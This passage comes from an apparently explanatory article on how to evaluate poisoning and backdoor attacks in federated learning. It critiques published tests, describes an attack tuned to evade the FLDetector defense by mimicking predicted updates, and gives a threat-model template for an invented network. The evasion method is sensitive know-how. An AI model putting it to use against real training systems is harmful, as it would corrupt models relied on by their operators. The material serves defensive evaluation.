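- **A single final score.** Only 4% of the papers reported results for individual clients. A final score can also come from a lucky round. Chen and colleagues instead average a backdoor's success over the last tenth of training and report how much it varies. In one of their tests, a backdoor worked well but made the model's ordinary accuracy collapse, so an operator would probably have noticed it.

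Khan and colleagues tuned an attack to FLDetector, a defense that predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. In their attack, a malicious client makes the same prediction, then adds a harmful change about as large as the normal prediction error. Some malicious clients escaped detection in all but one of the combinations tested. On a set of handwritten characters, all of them escaped, but FLDetector had also missed every attacker there under an older attack when the researchers added slight noise to the data. The results on simpler images are better evidence that tuning helps the attacker, because FLDetector had previously caught every attacker on them.

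Chen and colleagues conclude that published tests substantially overestimate the risk from poisoning. Their evidence covers backdoors in a simulation of 100 clients with no robust defence, and some still worked well under their more realistic conditions. Among the faults in published tests, fixed, high attacker shares make attacks look stronger, while easy data and untuned attacks make defences look stronger.

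### Testing the invented network

A test of the invented network should give honest and malicious devices different online times and draw each round's clients at random from the devices available. It can use fewer registered devices, but it should keep 200 clients per round. With only 20 clients per round, the attacker would control at least a quarter of them in about 37% of rounds instead of 5%.

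The designer should then run training without an attack, with the strongest published attacks that fit the adversary model, and with at least one attack tuned to the defence. The designer should repeat each test several times, because different random draws can produce very different results. Adding a run without the attacker's devices, as Malkani did, also helps.

### A template to fill in

The right-hand column shows how a designer might complete the template for the invented network with fake clients.

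| Entry | What to state | Invented network |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Requirements for joining, and their cost to an attacker | Free account, no attestation |
| Membership | Registered clients, by type and manufacturer | 99,500 honest, 500 compromised, 2,000 fake |
| Availability | Time online, on average and at the quietest hour | Honest: 10% on average, quietest hour not yet measured; attacker: always |
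| Checks | What the server can see and verify | Sees individual updates, can't verify devices or data |
| Aims | Who gains, and from what kind of damage | A rival that wants lower accuracy; backdoors also possible |
| Knowledge | Model, aggregation rule, honest updates | Knows the model and the rule, can only estimate honest updates |
| Coordination and timing | Shared plans, waiting, changes of tactics | All malicious clients follow one plan and adapt |
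| Budget | Money and access, converted into clients | $52,000 at the assumed prices |
| Condition | What the defence needs in every round | Fewer than 50 malicious clients out of 200 |
| Result | How often the attacker can violate the condition | About 5% of rounds; almost never without fake clients |
| Most sensitive assumptions | Changes that would reverse the result | Fake clients, honest devices' time online, B² |
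| Tests | Data split, participation, attacks and measures | Uneven data, random rounds of 200, one tuned attack, accuracy and backdoor success over the last tenth of training |
| Review | Events that would make the model out of date | New admission rules, a new device supplier, a fall in honest participation |
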